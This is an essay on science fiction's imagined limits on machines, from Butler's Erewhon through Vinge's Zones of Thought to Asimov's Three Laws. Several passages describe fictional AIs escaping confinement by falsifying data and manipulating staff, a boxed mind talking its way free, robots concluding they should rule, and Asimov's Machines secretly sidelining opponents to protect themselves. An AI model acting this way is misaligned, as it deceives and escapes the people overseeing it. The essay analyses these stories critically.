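# How science fiction imagines limits on what machines can do and decide

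## What it means to limit a machine in fiction

Science fiction has imagined artificial minds for about a century and a half, and ways to restrain them for most of that time. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its machines. Isaac Asimov's robots have Three Laws built into their brains that put human safety first. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a religious revolt called the Butlerian Jihad has eliminated computers, and specially trained people do the computing. Other writers have invented licences, inspectors, sealed laboratories and off switches. Some of these controls keep a machine from being clever while others keep it from acting on its own, and the difference matters in nearly all of these stories.

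A capability limit restricts what a machine can do or how intelligent it may become. In the *Mass Effect* video games, for example, a galactic council outlawed true artificial intelligence (AI) after a race of machines rose against its makers and killed millions of them. The council still allows "virtual intelligences", which, according to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki of storytelling devices, have no self-awareness and cannot learn beyond their programming.

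An autonomy limit restricts what a machine may decide or do without human permission, however capable it is. In the *Slingshot* books, the law forbids AIs to control a weapon without a human in the loop. The same law also limits their capability by forbidding them to modify themselves.

A machine can also have a tight limit on its autonomy and almost none on its capability, or the reverse. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the American novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, asks readers to picture a willing slave with a thousand times their own abilities, which satisfies every safe wish ("whatever that means", Vinge added) and still has 99.9% of its time free. That machine has a very tight autonomy limit and almost no capability limit. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) briefly mentions the opposite case in Chapter 8, with planets "kneedeep in replicant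 goo" and artificial immune systems so badly programmed that they turned whole races brainless. Goo can bury a planet without being intelligent, as long as it keeps copying itself and nobody can stop it. Asimov's "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" is a comic version, in which a robot with a brain fit for one job on the Moon gets lost on Earth. Its manufacturer panics because nobody can predict what so narrow a machine will do when surrounded by things it has never met.

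Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a machine both brilliant and bound for long. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than versions without them, and that people competing with one another would then favour the dangerous versions. If he is right, limiting a machine's autonomy always reduces its capability, and that loss eventually leads people to abandon the limit. The size of the loss matters, because nobody would have much reason to build a disobedient machine if an obedient one were just as capable. Vinge asserted the loss without working out how large it would be.

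### Where a limit can sit

A ban is a law or unwritten taboo that forbids a class of machines from existing. In the Noon Universe, the shared setting of Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's Soviet-era novels, engineers ran a self-aware computer called the Massachusetts Machine for four minutes before they managed to turn it off. The formal prohibition covers only that machine, but nobody on Earth has since dared to build anything like it.

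Licensing is milder than a ban, allowing machines to exist if their owners register them, let inspectors in and keep them below a set ceiling. The later series of the Japanese animated franchise *Macross* combine a ban with something close to licensing. AI research is illegal, but the simpler AIs that fly the "Ghost" drones stay in service under heavy oversight, with human-controlled systems in charge of them and much of their piloting skill removed.

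Other limits are placed in or around the machine. A built-in rule is part of the machine's design, so the machine cannot choose to break it. Confinement cuts a machine off, physically or electronically, from the world it could affect. An off switch belongs with confinement because both work only while people control the physical means of enforcing them. How a limit can fail depends largely on where it is placed. For example, a smuggler can break a law without the machine doing anything wrong, whereas a badly drafted built-in rule can cause harm even when everyone, including the machine, follows it exactly.

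Vinge's essay considers laws, confinement and built-in rules, and rejects all three. On laws, it alludes to *Dune* and then argues that advances in automation all bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument assumes a rival beyond the law's reach, and fictional bans often try to remove that rival by covering everyone. This doesn't always work. The ban in *Mass Effect* covers the whole galaxy, but a fringe group called Cerberus still secretly builds a true AI to run its best ship. The ban even helps Cerberus hide the AI, because outsiders think nobody sane would put a true AI in charge of a ship and so assume the ship's computer is a legal virtual intelligence.

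Vinge discussed confinement in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could hold superhuman devices inside rules or physical barriers and safely examine what the devices produced. Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, ten years of thought for the prisoner take about five minutes of the masters' time. The argument depends on the masters acting on what they hear. They would be much safer if they ignored every word, but it's hard to see why they would then keep such a prisoner.

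### The Zones of Thought

A limit can also come from nature, so that nobody has to legislate, design or guard it. Clute (2020), in the *Introduction* to a reissue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, points to a forerunner in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had always hampered electrical processes, including those in brains. Outside that region, people become far more intelligent.

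Vinge replaced Anderson's single event with geography. The galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* has four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought, and how intelligent a mind can be depends on where it is. The Unthinking Depths are at the core, where even living creatures can barely think. The Slow Zone surrounds them and contains Earth. Human brains work normally there, but nothing travels faster than light and a self-conscious AI is very unlikely. The Beyond is the next region out, with fast ships, conscious machines and millions of species. The outermost region is the Transcend, where minds called Powers arise, which everyone else can only compare to gods. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*, superhuman AI is already possible in the Beyond. The novel seems stricter. In Chapter 7, Ravna Bergsndot, a human employee of an interstellar communications company, reflects that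 a truly superhuman mind can only be built in the Transcend.

The same chapter describes a crossing of one of the boundaries. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, had joined a fleet of twenty ships in search of advanced civilizations. The fleet's captain reasoned that such civilizations must live near the galactic core, which was exactly the wrong direction. The ships fell silent one after another. The survivors suspected faulty components, and by the end Pham's crew were "staggering around at about IQ 60" and fiddling with the life support, which is probably what killed them. None of them thought to blame the region of space. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the prequel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), similarly observes that nobody in the Slow Zone can tell that they live under a limit, because to them it is just the way things are.

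Ravna is glad of the Zones. She calls them "a natural protection" and thinks human-like minds would probably not exist without them, since the Powers can't effectively reach into the lower regions. The plot concerns people who gave up that protection. Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilization, opened an ancient archive at a laboratory in the Transcend, more than a hundred light-years from home. By following its instructions, they woke a hostile Power that the books call the Blight. Pham asks why they couldn't test the archive at a safe distance and stop when it misbehaved. Blueshell, a trader, answers that such caution is enough in the Middle or Low Beyond, however sophisticated the threat. In the Transcend, however, the archive's recipes become sentient once somebody runs them.

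Ravna then guesses how the laboratory fell. Programs leak onto its local network and falsify the data, and the most careful staff start to look incompetent. False emergencies seem to call for stronger devices with fewer safeguards, and the staff build them. So confinement works in this novel only below a limit that something else enforces, and above that limit it lasts until the confined programs learn to manage the staff.

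People can escape a natural limit by moving to where it doesn't apply. Blueshell explains that the side with better computers wins almost any economic or military competition, so races are always migrating outward to get them. The essay makes the same argument about competition, except that there it leads people to break laws rather than emigrate. The limit is also incomplete, because some devices that can be made only at the top of the Beyond still work further down, where they are the greatest physical wealth.

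Vinge did not offer the Zones as a forecast. In the essay, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which left science fiction writers facing "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not describe what came after. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), an appreciation of the novel, presents the Zones as his way around that wall, first tried in the 1988 story "The Blabber". In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), Vinge called the notion "just a fiction to make these stories possible". It seems fair to suspect that the limits in other books also exist in part to make their stories possible. A society without computers may be a warning or a proposal, but it is also a convenient setting for human characters who need something important to do.

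### Five questions

The same five questions can be put to any of these arrangements, and the Zones give odd answers to most of them.

1. Why does the limit exist? A past war with machines is the stock reason, though there are others. In Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* series many worlds restrict AI partly because using one means enslaving a mind. Nobody in Vinge's novels knows why the galaxy has Zones.

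2. Where does the line run? It may follow intelligence, or self-awareness, or something more arbitrary. The Federation in *Star Trek: Picard* bans synthetic life-forms and carries on employing sapient holograms. Lines also date. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024) points out that real engineers have already built things, such as live translation between languages, that Vinge placed out of reach of the Slow Zone.

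3. Who enforces it? The role-playing game *Cyberspace* has an international agency for the purpose. The Terran Confederacy, in the book series of that name, bombards suspected AI laboratories from orbit, and sometimes the rest of the planet as well. The Zones need no enforcer, which also means there is nobody to bribe.

4. What are the substitutes, and whom do they empower? A substitute is a person, institution or simpler device that does the work a forbidden machine would have done. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place in the Slow Zone, where good AI is unavailable, and one of its human factions, the Emergents, has made do with people. They use an adapted brain disease to turn captives into obsessive specialists called the Focused. The Emergents' rulers get much of what an AI would have given them, and the cost falls on the slaves.

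5. How does it end? Sometimes a limit just lapses. In the 2003 *Battlestar Galactica* the human colonies had banned networked computers, which their machine enemies could take over, and then gradually stopped bothering. The *Galactica* is among the few ships to survive the next attack because its commander never gave up the old rule. *A Fire Upon the Deep* goes the other way and tightens the limit. Pham sets off a device that pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years. It engulfs the Blight, along with thousands of civilizations that depended on the technology of the Beyond, and trillions die.

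The fiction that treats this question most fully spans more than 150 years. Butler wrote about machines supplanting people in an 1863 article, "Darwin among the Machines", and expanded the idea in *Erewhon* in 1872. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) depicted a robot revolt. Asimov set out the Three Laws in 1942, and by 1947 Jack Williamson had replied with robots whose obedience smothers everyone they serve. *Dune* appeared in 1965, Herbert's *Destination: Void* and D. F. Jones's *Colossus* in 1966, and James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* in 1979. The last three concern whether people can isolate a powerful machine or turn it off. John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983) mocked Asimov's laws, and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) included a police force for AIs. Iain M. Banks began the Culture novels, about a society that hardly limits its machines at all, in 1987, and published *The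 Algebraist*, about a society that hunts them down, in 2004. Ian McDonald's *River of Gods*, which features licensed AIs in a future India, came out the same year, and Cory Doctorow's responses to Asimov followed soon afterwards. Martha Wells's Murderbot, a security machine that narrates its own restraints, first appeared in 2017, and the series continued into the 2020s. Dozens of other works contain bans on machines, but many of these are only a line of backstory. This report focuses on these works because each shows a different arrangement in enough detail to examine.

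## Erewhon: a country that destroyed its machines

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who was farming sheep about 90 miles away and had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The letter is in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), published after his death.

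Butler wrote that machines had developed from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal or plant had changed. Natural selection drives change in living things, and usefulness to people plays the same part among machines, because people keep and improve whatever serves them best. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he concluded, and in time man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler thought this might be quite comfortable, since machines would still need people to feed them, mend them and help produce their young, and so would have reason to treat people kindly. The letter then abruptly calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, at once, and a return to the primeval condition of the race. Butler argued that if anyone replied that this was impossible, it would only prove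 that people were already slaves.

No evidence could count against that last argument, which is a reason to distrust it. People couldn't give up farming either, but few would say that wheat governs them.

Butler rewrote the piece for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* in 1872. By then he had dropped the demand to destroy every machine. He presented the argument as "The Book of the Machines", a document within the story, and invented a country that acted on it.

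### The Book of the Machines

In Butler's *Erewhon or, Over the Range*, an English traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a people living roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. They punish people for being ill and treat embezzlement as a disease. Their ancestors knew more about machinery than Victorian England did, but destroyed their machines after a professor of "hypothetics", the study of impossible contingencies, persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race. Chapters 23 to 25 are the traveller's translation of the professor's book.

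The professor's treatise opens by arguing that machines could become conscious. The earth was once a hot ball with a cooling crust, and anyone looking at it then would have denied that it could ever produce a mind. Since it did, some new kind of mind may yet appear, perhaps in machines. The professor then addresses readers who think a steam engine obviously has no mind. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If that counts as a low form of consciousness, then some of what engines do may count too. If it doesn't, and evolution is true, then people are descended from things with no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

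This is a decent reply to someone who calls machine minds impossible, but it gives no reason to expect them. Machines may also not need minds to displace people. The narrator of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), by the novelist George Eliot, fears that machines will take over even the most intellectual work, and finally the planet, without being aware of anything. Eliot's version, unlike Butler's, doesn't assume that machines will become conscious. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, compares the two and notes that Butler suspected Eliot of copying him.

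The professor fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, while machines have made their great strides in the last thousand, and the world may last another twenty million. Fast early progress may not continue, an objection he partly sees. He grants that pistons and flywheels may stay much the same for ages, as hearts and eyes have among animals, but he dismisses the hope that engines will therefore stop improving as "too good to be true", without giving an argument. One of his guesses has held up well. He imagined machines that would hear without needing a driver's ears and would speak a language as intricate as ours, and a century and a half after Butler wrote, computers do both.

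The professor wants to freeze invention and also to destroy the more advanced machines already in use, though he admits that they are harmless in themselves. He needs other arguments for destroying them, because a freeze would seem to be enough if the danger is that machines are developing too quickly.

One objection is that machines can't be a form of life because they can't breed. He answers that red clover can't breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and that machines likewise reproduce with people's help. No steam engine ever made another steam engine, but he thinks of an engine as "a city or society", each part of which is bred by other machines specialized for that part.

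The comparison has an obvious gap, since people can stop building engines, as the professor is urging them to do, but a bee can't decide to give up clover. The professor answers that nobody really decides anything. An engine driver can stop the train whenever he wants, but he only wants to when his orders or an obstruction make him, and he obeys orders because his masters supply him with food and warmth, much as he supplies the engine with coal. Even if this is true, the comparison still fails, because a persuasive book also influences what people do, and in the novel this one persuades a whole country to destroy its machines.

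The professor's argument about competition is stronger. Animals, he says, improve by struggling with one another. Machines can't struggle, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects to adopt better machines "is left behind in the race of competition". No manufacturer can safely stop alone, even if all of them would like to. The professor concludes that the whole country must stop together, whereas Vinge used the same reasoning more than a century later to argue that bans are futile. A national ban is easier for Erewhon because the country lies behind high mountains and has no apparent rival.

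His best-known line is that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". To support this, he imagines people losing all their tools, clothing, machine-made food and knowledge of mechanics, and concludes that all but a few stragglers would be dead within six weeks. Many stokers, colliers and coal merchants already serve the engines, he argues, and he suspects that more people tend machinery than tend other people.

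But depending on a thing is different from being ruled by it. The professor himself says that machines are nearly as necessary to civilisation as air, yet air does not rule us. To rule people through something they depend on, someone must be able to withhold it and ask for something in return. A steam engine's owner can do this but the engine can't, and in the professor's own example the driver's masters are the people who pay him. Much of what the professor describes as servitude to machines looks like ordinary employment. His argument still supports a smaller claim, that dependence builds up gradually and makes a machine harder to remove later, whoever is giving the orders, and this is a reason to act early.

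Some of the professor's countrymen are untroubled because they expect machines to look after people as people look after dogs, and think the change will come too slowly to hurt anyone's pride. Butler had written something close to this in his own voice in 1863. The professor has no argument against it. He says that the idea of his descendants being surpassed horrifies him as much as the idea that his remote ancestors were not human. But the dilemma about the potato relied on humans having non-human ancestors, so the passage is probably meant to be funny.

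He proposes that Erewhon destroy every machine it can spare, since destroying them all would kill everyone. He expects hardship, comparing the sudden loss of steam power to a doubling of the population with no extra food. He would have preferred to scrap the inventions of the last five hundred years, but will settle for three hundred, and warns that "less than this will be insufficient".

### Two hundred and seventy-one years

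The Erewhonians destroyed all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years and forbade every further invention or improvement. According to Butler's narrator, they chose this limit after all parties had argued for several years over a certain kind of mangle, a device for pressing laundry that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous, and 271 years was just high enough to exclude it.

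Erewhon's lawmakers used a cut-off date to protect people from thinking machines. This was a strange method, but the professor's arguments had left them few others. He had argued that a machine is only a device, that a hen's eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup, and that nobody can say where consciousness begins. Neither "machine" nor "conscious" could then serve as a legal test. To apply a cut-off date, a magistrate only has to find out when a thing came into use.

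The drawback is that a machine's age is almost no guide to its danger, as the mangle shows. The number is also less neutral than it looks, because the parties decided what to do about the mangle first and then chose a number to fit. Later fictional bans, such as Frank Herbert's Butlerian Jihad, whose name recalls Butler's, mostly prohibit machines that think, whatever their age. That is closer to the actual worry, but it brings back the question the Erewhonians had avoided of how to tell whether a machine thinks.

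The ban works only by limiting what machines can do. Nobody in the story suggests keeping an advanced machine and requiring it to obey. The professor considers whether people could rule machines by moral influence, but rejects the idea because he doesn't think it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's "moral sense".

Destroying the machines caused deep misery, and then a backlash that nearly succeeded. Machinists and anti-machinists fought a civil war for many years, which is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won and treated the losers so severely that no trace of opposition remained.

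The Erewhonians might have destroyed every mechanical appliance in the kingdom if the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion hadn't stopped them. These professors teach at the Colleges of Unreason, Erewhon's university, where the accepted doctrine is that "an illogical mean is better than the sheer absurdity of an extreme". Butler makes fun of the colleges for two chapters, but here their muddled thinking saves the country from applying the argument against machines consistently.

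The same Professors insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in the art of war during the fighting, which also produced several new weapons. The party that feared rapid mechanical progress therefore relied on it to win. Weapons are probably the first exemption any real government would ask for and the last it would give up. In Erewhon, that exemption seems to have lapsed. The narrator sees people shooting birds with crossbows, and gunpowder is unknown, or at least out of use. He skips the details of the wars, so readers never learn how the winners came to give up their best weapons.

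The victors tried to erase knowledge of machines by wrecking the more complicated ones and burning the engineers' workshops and all treatises on mechanics. But about two hundred years before the narrator's visit, once tempers had cooled, scholars began to hunt for surviving fragments and write new treatises explaining what each machine had done. They studied engines as an English antiquarian might study the Druids, with no thought of using them, and the law against machines remained in force.

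The narrator discovers all this through his watch. Soon after he arrives, a magistrate searches him, finds the watch and looks at it with hatred. He takes the narrator to the town museum, past broken steam engines and a rusted railway carriage, to a case of old clocks and watches, and compares them with the narrator's. The narrator surrenders his watch to the collection and goes to prison. His offence is grave because the law treats anyone who invents or improves a machine as suffering from typhus fever, which Erewhonians regard as one of the worst crimes. Officials later tell him that the law can be lenient because such offences have become rare and he is a stranger, particularly one with beautiful light hair.

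In the novel, ordinary magistrates enforce the ban, without a special police force, but it probably depends more on education. The Professor of Worldly Wisdom holds that a university's duty is to make students think as their elders do, and he presides over a Society for the Suppression of Useless Knowledge. When the narrator says that progress requires some self-seeking, another professor agrees and says, "therefore we object to progress". A law against all invention may need this attitude, because any clever person could break it by accident.

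An older Erewhonian ban, on eating meat, was much less effective than the ban on machines. Suspicious numbers of sheep and pigs were said to have committed suicide. Dogs began killing farm animals, which counted as natural deaths, and butchers displayed lambs with an inspector's label certifying that they had been killed in self-defence. Butler doesn't explain why only the machine ban held, but it was probably because people still wanted meat and had livestock within reach. A steam engine requires coal, workshops and trained engineers, and after a few generations few people would have missed machines they had never used.

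Erewhonians mainly use muscle in place of machines. The narrator travels by horse, crosses rivers by ferry, and enters the capital along a raised road that was once a railway. The fields are in excellent order, and the people are the healthiest and best-looking he has ever seen, though Erewhon imprisons people for catching cold, which would tend to keep the sick out of sight. The rich are at least as well off as they were before the machines were destroyed. The merchant who takes the narrator in is "a man of at least 500,000 horse-power", because Erewhonians measure a fortune by how much weight it could pay to have lifted.

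### Machines as limbs

That way of counting money came from a second writer, who made the only serious reply to the professor. This writer regarded machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The writer called man a "machinate mammal", and by this argument the professor was asking people to cut off their own limbs.

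Butler had tried out this theory in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), which he sent from England and the *Press* printed in July 1865. In it he corrects "a previous correspondent", actually himself, who had mistaken machines for living rivals. He also says that rich and poor now differ in physical organisation far more than the so-called races do, since a rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself whenever he wants to travel. He calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen.

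It's a joke, but it raises the question of who owns the machines, which the professor ignores. The second writer's one serious fear also concerns equality. Machines might make people's powers so equal that the weak would survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body withered to a remnant. *Babbage Meets Darwin* presents this as Butler's own warning about machines. But in the novel it comes from the man defending them, in a country that jails the sick, so Butler probably did not mean it seriously.

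The limb theory plainly fits spades and umbrellas better than the professor's theory does, but it works less well for a machine that regulates itself. The professor had already pointed to the governor, which controls a steam engine's speed without anyone touching it, and to engines that supply themselves with oil. A limb does what its owner wants, and that description fits a machine less well the more the machine adjusts its own behaviour. Neither writer says how much self-regulation would make a machine a rival rather than a limb. The Erewhonians thought the professor had won the argument.

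### Did Butler mean it?

Several reviewers in 1872 took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler was dismayed and wrote to Darwin to explain. In the letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make nonsense plausible. His target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler, a defence of Christianity that reasons from likenesses between religion and nature. In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June, Samuel Butler again firmly denied that he meant to laugh at Darwin, and hinted at the real target without naming it. Darwin doesn't seem to have been offended. Butler visited him eight days after the letter, according to the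 diary of Darwin's wife, cited by the Darwin Correspondence Project.

Despite this explanation, *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that commentators still disagree about whether Butler was supporting Darwin or criticising him. An online essay that borrows the 1863 letter's title, *darwin among the machines*, reports that Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, took the letter's ideas seriously and discounted only the call to destroy every machine.

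Butler's letter is good evidence of whom he was mocking, but weaker evidence that he thought the whole subject silly, because he was trying to reassure a man he revered and had already been returning to the joke for nine years. The professor's self-contradictions do support him, since a sincere advocate would surely have removed them. So does Butler's 1901 preface, where he says that the limb theory, which he had given to the losing side, led him to the account of life in his *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still believed to be sound.

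Some of the steps toward an absurd conclusion can be sensible. The comparisons with clover and potatoes fit Butler's description of ingenuity and distortion, but the points about competition and dependence don't require an engine to resemble an animal and would hold even if no machine ever became conscious.

### How the ban ended

In *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later* (1901), Butler sends his traveller, now called Higgs, back to the country he had escaped by balloon. The first people he meets are two professors, one of whom carries a watch exactly like the one that had got Higgs into trouble.

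The Erewhonians had taken the balloon flight for a miracle and made Higgs the centre of a new religion. The King agreed to establish it only on certain conditions, including the repeal of the laws against machinery. He expected machines to bring in more revenue. He also needed to placate the Queen, who had set her heart on having a watch and hadn't forgiven him for executing the balloon's builders. The university resisted, but the new religion had given great authority to its allies, the Musical Banks (Butler's parody of the Church), and the university thought it wise to yield.

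The ban had lasted four or five hundred years (the first novel gives both figures), but it fell within about twenty years of a watch entering the country. Its end did not require anyone to refute the professor or any machine to act. The court had already been treating the law loosely. The King had let the Queen's people build a gas balloon, which is hard to reconcile with a prohibition on all new inventions.

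By the time Higgs returns, the town of Fairmead has an iron and steel works. On the road he passes its workmen marching behind a banner that reads "Science as well as Sunchildism". Sunchildism is the new religion. His companion Mr Balmy, a devout old man, can't bear to look. Balmy is sure that the repeal will lead to serious evils, but the evil he fears is unbelief among factory workers, who have started to say that the miracle was only a balloon.

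## Asimov's robots: rules built into every machine

Isaac Asimov, an American writer who trained as a chemist, rejected solutions like that of the Erewhonians, who protected themselves from machines by doing without them. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) he admitted that knowledge has its dangers but asked whether the proper response was "a retreat from knowledge". He wanted people to use their knowledge as a barrier against the harm it might do.

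In his 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, Asimov recalled that the robot stories of his youth fell into two classes. Most had menacing robots, and he soon couldn't stand them. A smaller number had lovable robots that cruel people mistreated, and in June 1939 he sat down to write one of these, "Robbie", about a little girl and her robot nurse. As he wrote, he began to think of robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers", with safety features and particular jobs to do, and a robot of that kind has no reason to rise against its maker.

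Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the old fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker. Many of his characters have this fear, most strongly towards robots that look human. The word "complex" suggests the fear is irrational, though some of his plots give people reasonable grounds for it.

### The Laws and their order

Asimov credited the Three Laws of Robotics to his magazine editor, John W. Campbell, and dated them to a conversation in December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them. All three first appeared together in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). Slightly shortened, they are:

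1. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let a human being come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Each law overrides the ones below it. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone, but it must walk into a fire if a person tells it to. The Second Law doesn't mention owners, so any human being can give the orders.

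Engineers build the Laws into the robot's "positronic brain", a device that Asimov invented and never explained in much detail. The Laws limit a robot's autonomy but not its capability, since nothing in them stops a robot from becoming cleverer than everyone it serves. The clause about inaction is unusual. Most safety rules forbid a machine to cause harm, but this one also requires it to prevent harm, so a robot may have to step in without being asked, or even against orders.

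### "Runaround"

Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, both engineers, have come to Mercury with one modern robot, Speedy, to see whether a mining station is worth reopening. The photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later the robot hasn't come back. Donovan has plotted its radio signal on a map, and the dots form a rough circle around the pool. When the men get close enough to call to Speedy, it staggers about, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

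Powell works out the cause by reasoning from the Laws. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a kind of pressure to act, and the robot follows the strongest one. Donovan had given his order casually, so the pressure to obey was weak. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law in this model. Carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron in that heat, seeps out of the ground near the pool, so the danger grows as the robot approaches. At a certain distance the two pressures are equal. Self-protection drives Speedy back if it goes any closer, and the order draws it in again if it retreats. Moving around the pool at that distance changes neither pressure, so Speedy circles it. The conflict also disables about half of its brain, which is why it seems drunk.

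A small model, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Asimov, makes the balance easier to see. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with the same strength, O, at every distance, while self-protection pushes it away with strength S/(1 + r), where r is the distance from the pool in miles. The push is S at the edge of the pool and half of S a mile away. The robot circles where the pull and the push are equal, at r = S/O − 1. If Speedy's strengthened Third Law has S = 12, the results are as follows.

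| Strength of the order (O) | Where Speedy ends up |
|---|---|
| 3 | circling 3 miles out |
| 4 | circling 2 miles out |
| 6 | circling 1 mile out |
| 8 | circling half a mile out |
| more than 12 | at the pool |

Suppose Donovan's casual order had a strength of 4. A robot with a weaker Third Law (S = 3) would have reached the pool, because the push against it would never have risen above 3. Speedy was stranded only because Donovan gave the order casually and his makers had strengthened his Third Law, and neither seemed like a mistake at the time.

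The model also shows why the first rescue fails. Donovan proposes to drive Speedy back towards the men by making more carbon monoxide, using oxalic acid, which gives off the gas when hot. Doubling the danger raises S to 24 and moves the circle from two miles out to five, but the circle returns to two miles once the gas has drifted away. Similarly, in the story, Speedy bounds towards the men, then slows down and returns to its circle. Powell sees that they have to "get outside both rules". He walks into the sunlight until he is too far out to return alone, and tells Speedy that he is dying. The First Law overrides everything else, so Speedy carries him to the shade. Donovan then sends the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

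In "Runaround," Speedy would not circle the selenium pool if robots followed the Laws as written. The Third Law applies only where it doesn't conflict with the Second, so even the weakest order should override the strongest drive for self-preservation, and Speedy should have gone straight to the pool despite the danger. The engineers had given the Laws adjustable strengths instead of a strict ranking. They may have had little choice, since under a strict ranking any careless remark could destroy a robot worth as much as a battleship. The famous wording is therefore only a rough description of how the robots work. The First Law didn't make Speedy fetch the selenium at the start either, although the men would die without it, apparently because nobody had told the robot that lives were at stake.

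### Harm, inaction and who is human

In "Liar!" (1941), the difficulty is how to define "harm". A robot called Herbie can read minds, so it knows which truths would hurt people. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they hope to hear. Eventually it faces a question where answering and staying silent would both hurt someone, and its brain collapses. If "harm" had meant only bodily injury, Herbie would have had no reason to lie, but robots would also have been free to torment people with words.

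In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people weaken the First Law for convenience. Staff at a research base work for short periods near gamma rays, in doses that do them little harm, but their robots keep rushing in to save them, and the rays wreck the robots' brains. To stop this, officials obtain some robots whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being but does not require them to prevent harm. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, thinks this is a terrible idea. LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot*, an online study guide, summarises her example. An altered robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight before it hurt him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could then choose not to catch it, and the man would die without the robot having broken its law.

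One of the altered robots hides among 62 identical-looking ordinary ones, and Calvin has to find it. In the first test, her team drops a weight towards a man ten times in front of each robot, with a safeguard to keep it from hitting him. All 63 robots jump to save him every time. The altered one has no built-in duty to do so, but it can copy the others. In the test that works, Calvin appears to be in danger, and the ordinary robots stay where they are because they believe gamma rays would destroy them before they could reach her. The altered one moves because its training at the base has taught it to recognise the rays as harmless infrared. Calvin therefore finds it through its extra knowledge, and neither test exposes the missing clause. It then tries to attack her, which even its shortened law should have prevented, and her colleagues destroy it with real gamma rays.

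The Laws also depend on a robot knowing who is human. Asimov had devised them to get away from the plot in which a creature overthrows its maker, but he derived that plot from them in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). The story begins with the sensible worry that a robot required to obey human beings might have to obey children, criminals and well-meaning people who don't know what they are talking about. A robot named George Ten concludes that it should give most weight to people who are fit "by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order, and that it should ignore physical shape when judging who is fit. George Ten and its companion, George Nine, then apply this test to everyone they know and find that the two fittest human beings are themselves. They wait for the day when robots will rule.

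The Georges arrive at their definition of "human" by honest reasoning, but a manufacturer could install a bad definition on purpose. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have built robots that recognise only those with a Solarian accent as human. These robots can kill anyone without the accent and still obey the First Law.

### Machines that look after humanity

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines each run the economy of one region of the world. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, learns that the Machines have been making small errors. A project falls behind or a company loses business, and the victims tend to be connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects that the Society is disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants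 to suppress it.

Calvin tells him not to bother, because the Machines are making the errors deliberately. They have reasoned that humanity would suffer without them, so anyone who opposes them endangers it. They harm these opponents no "more than minimally", in her words, by easing them out of positions of influence. They keep this secret because the truth would upset everyone.

Self-protection is supposed to be a robot's lowest duty, but here it has become part of the highest one. Any machine that people depend on can reason the same way, and the more useful it is, the stronger its argument becomes. Butler's professor needed an example like the Machines, which decide who prospers, but didn't have one. A steam engine can't withhold its services to get its way.

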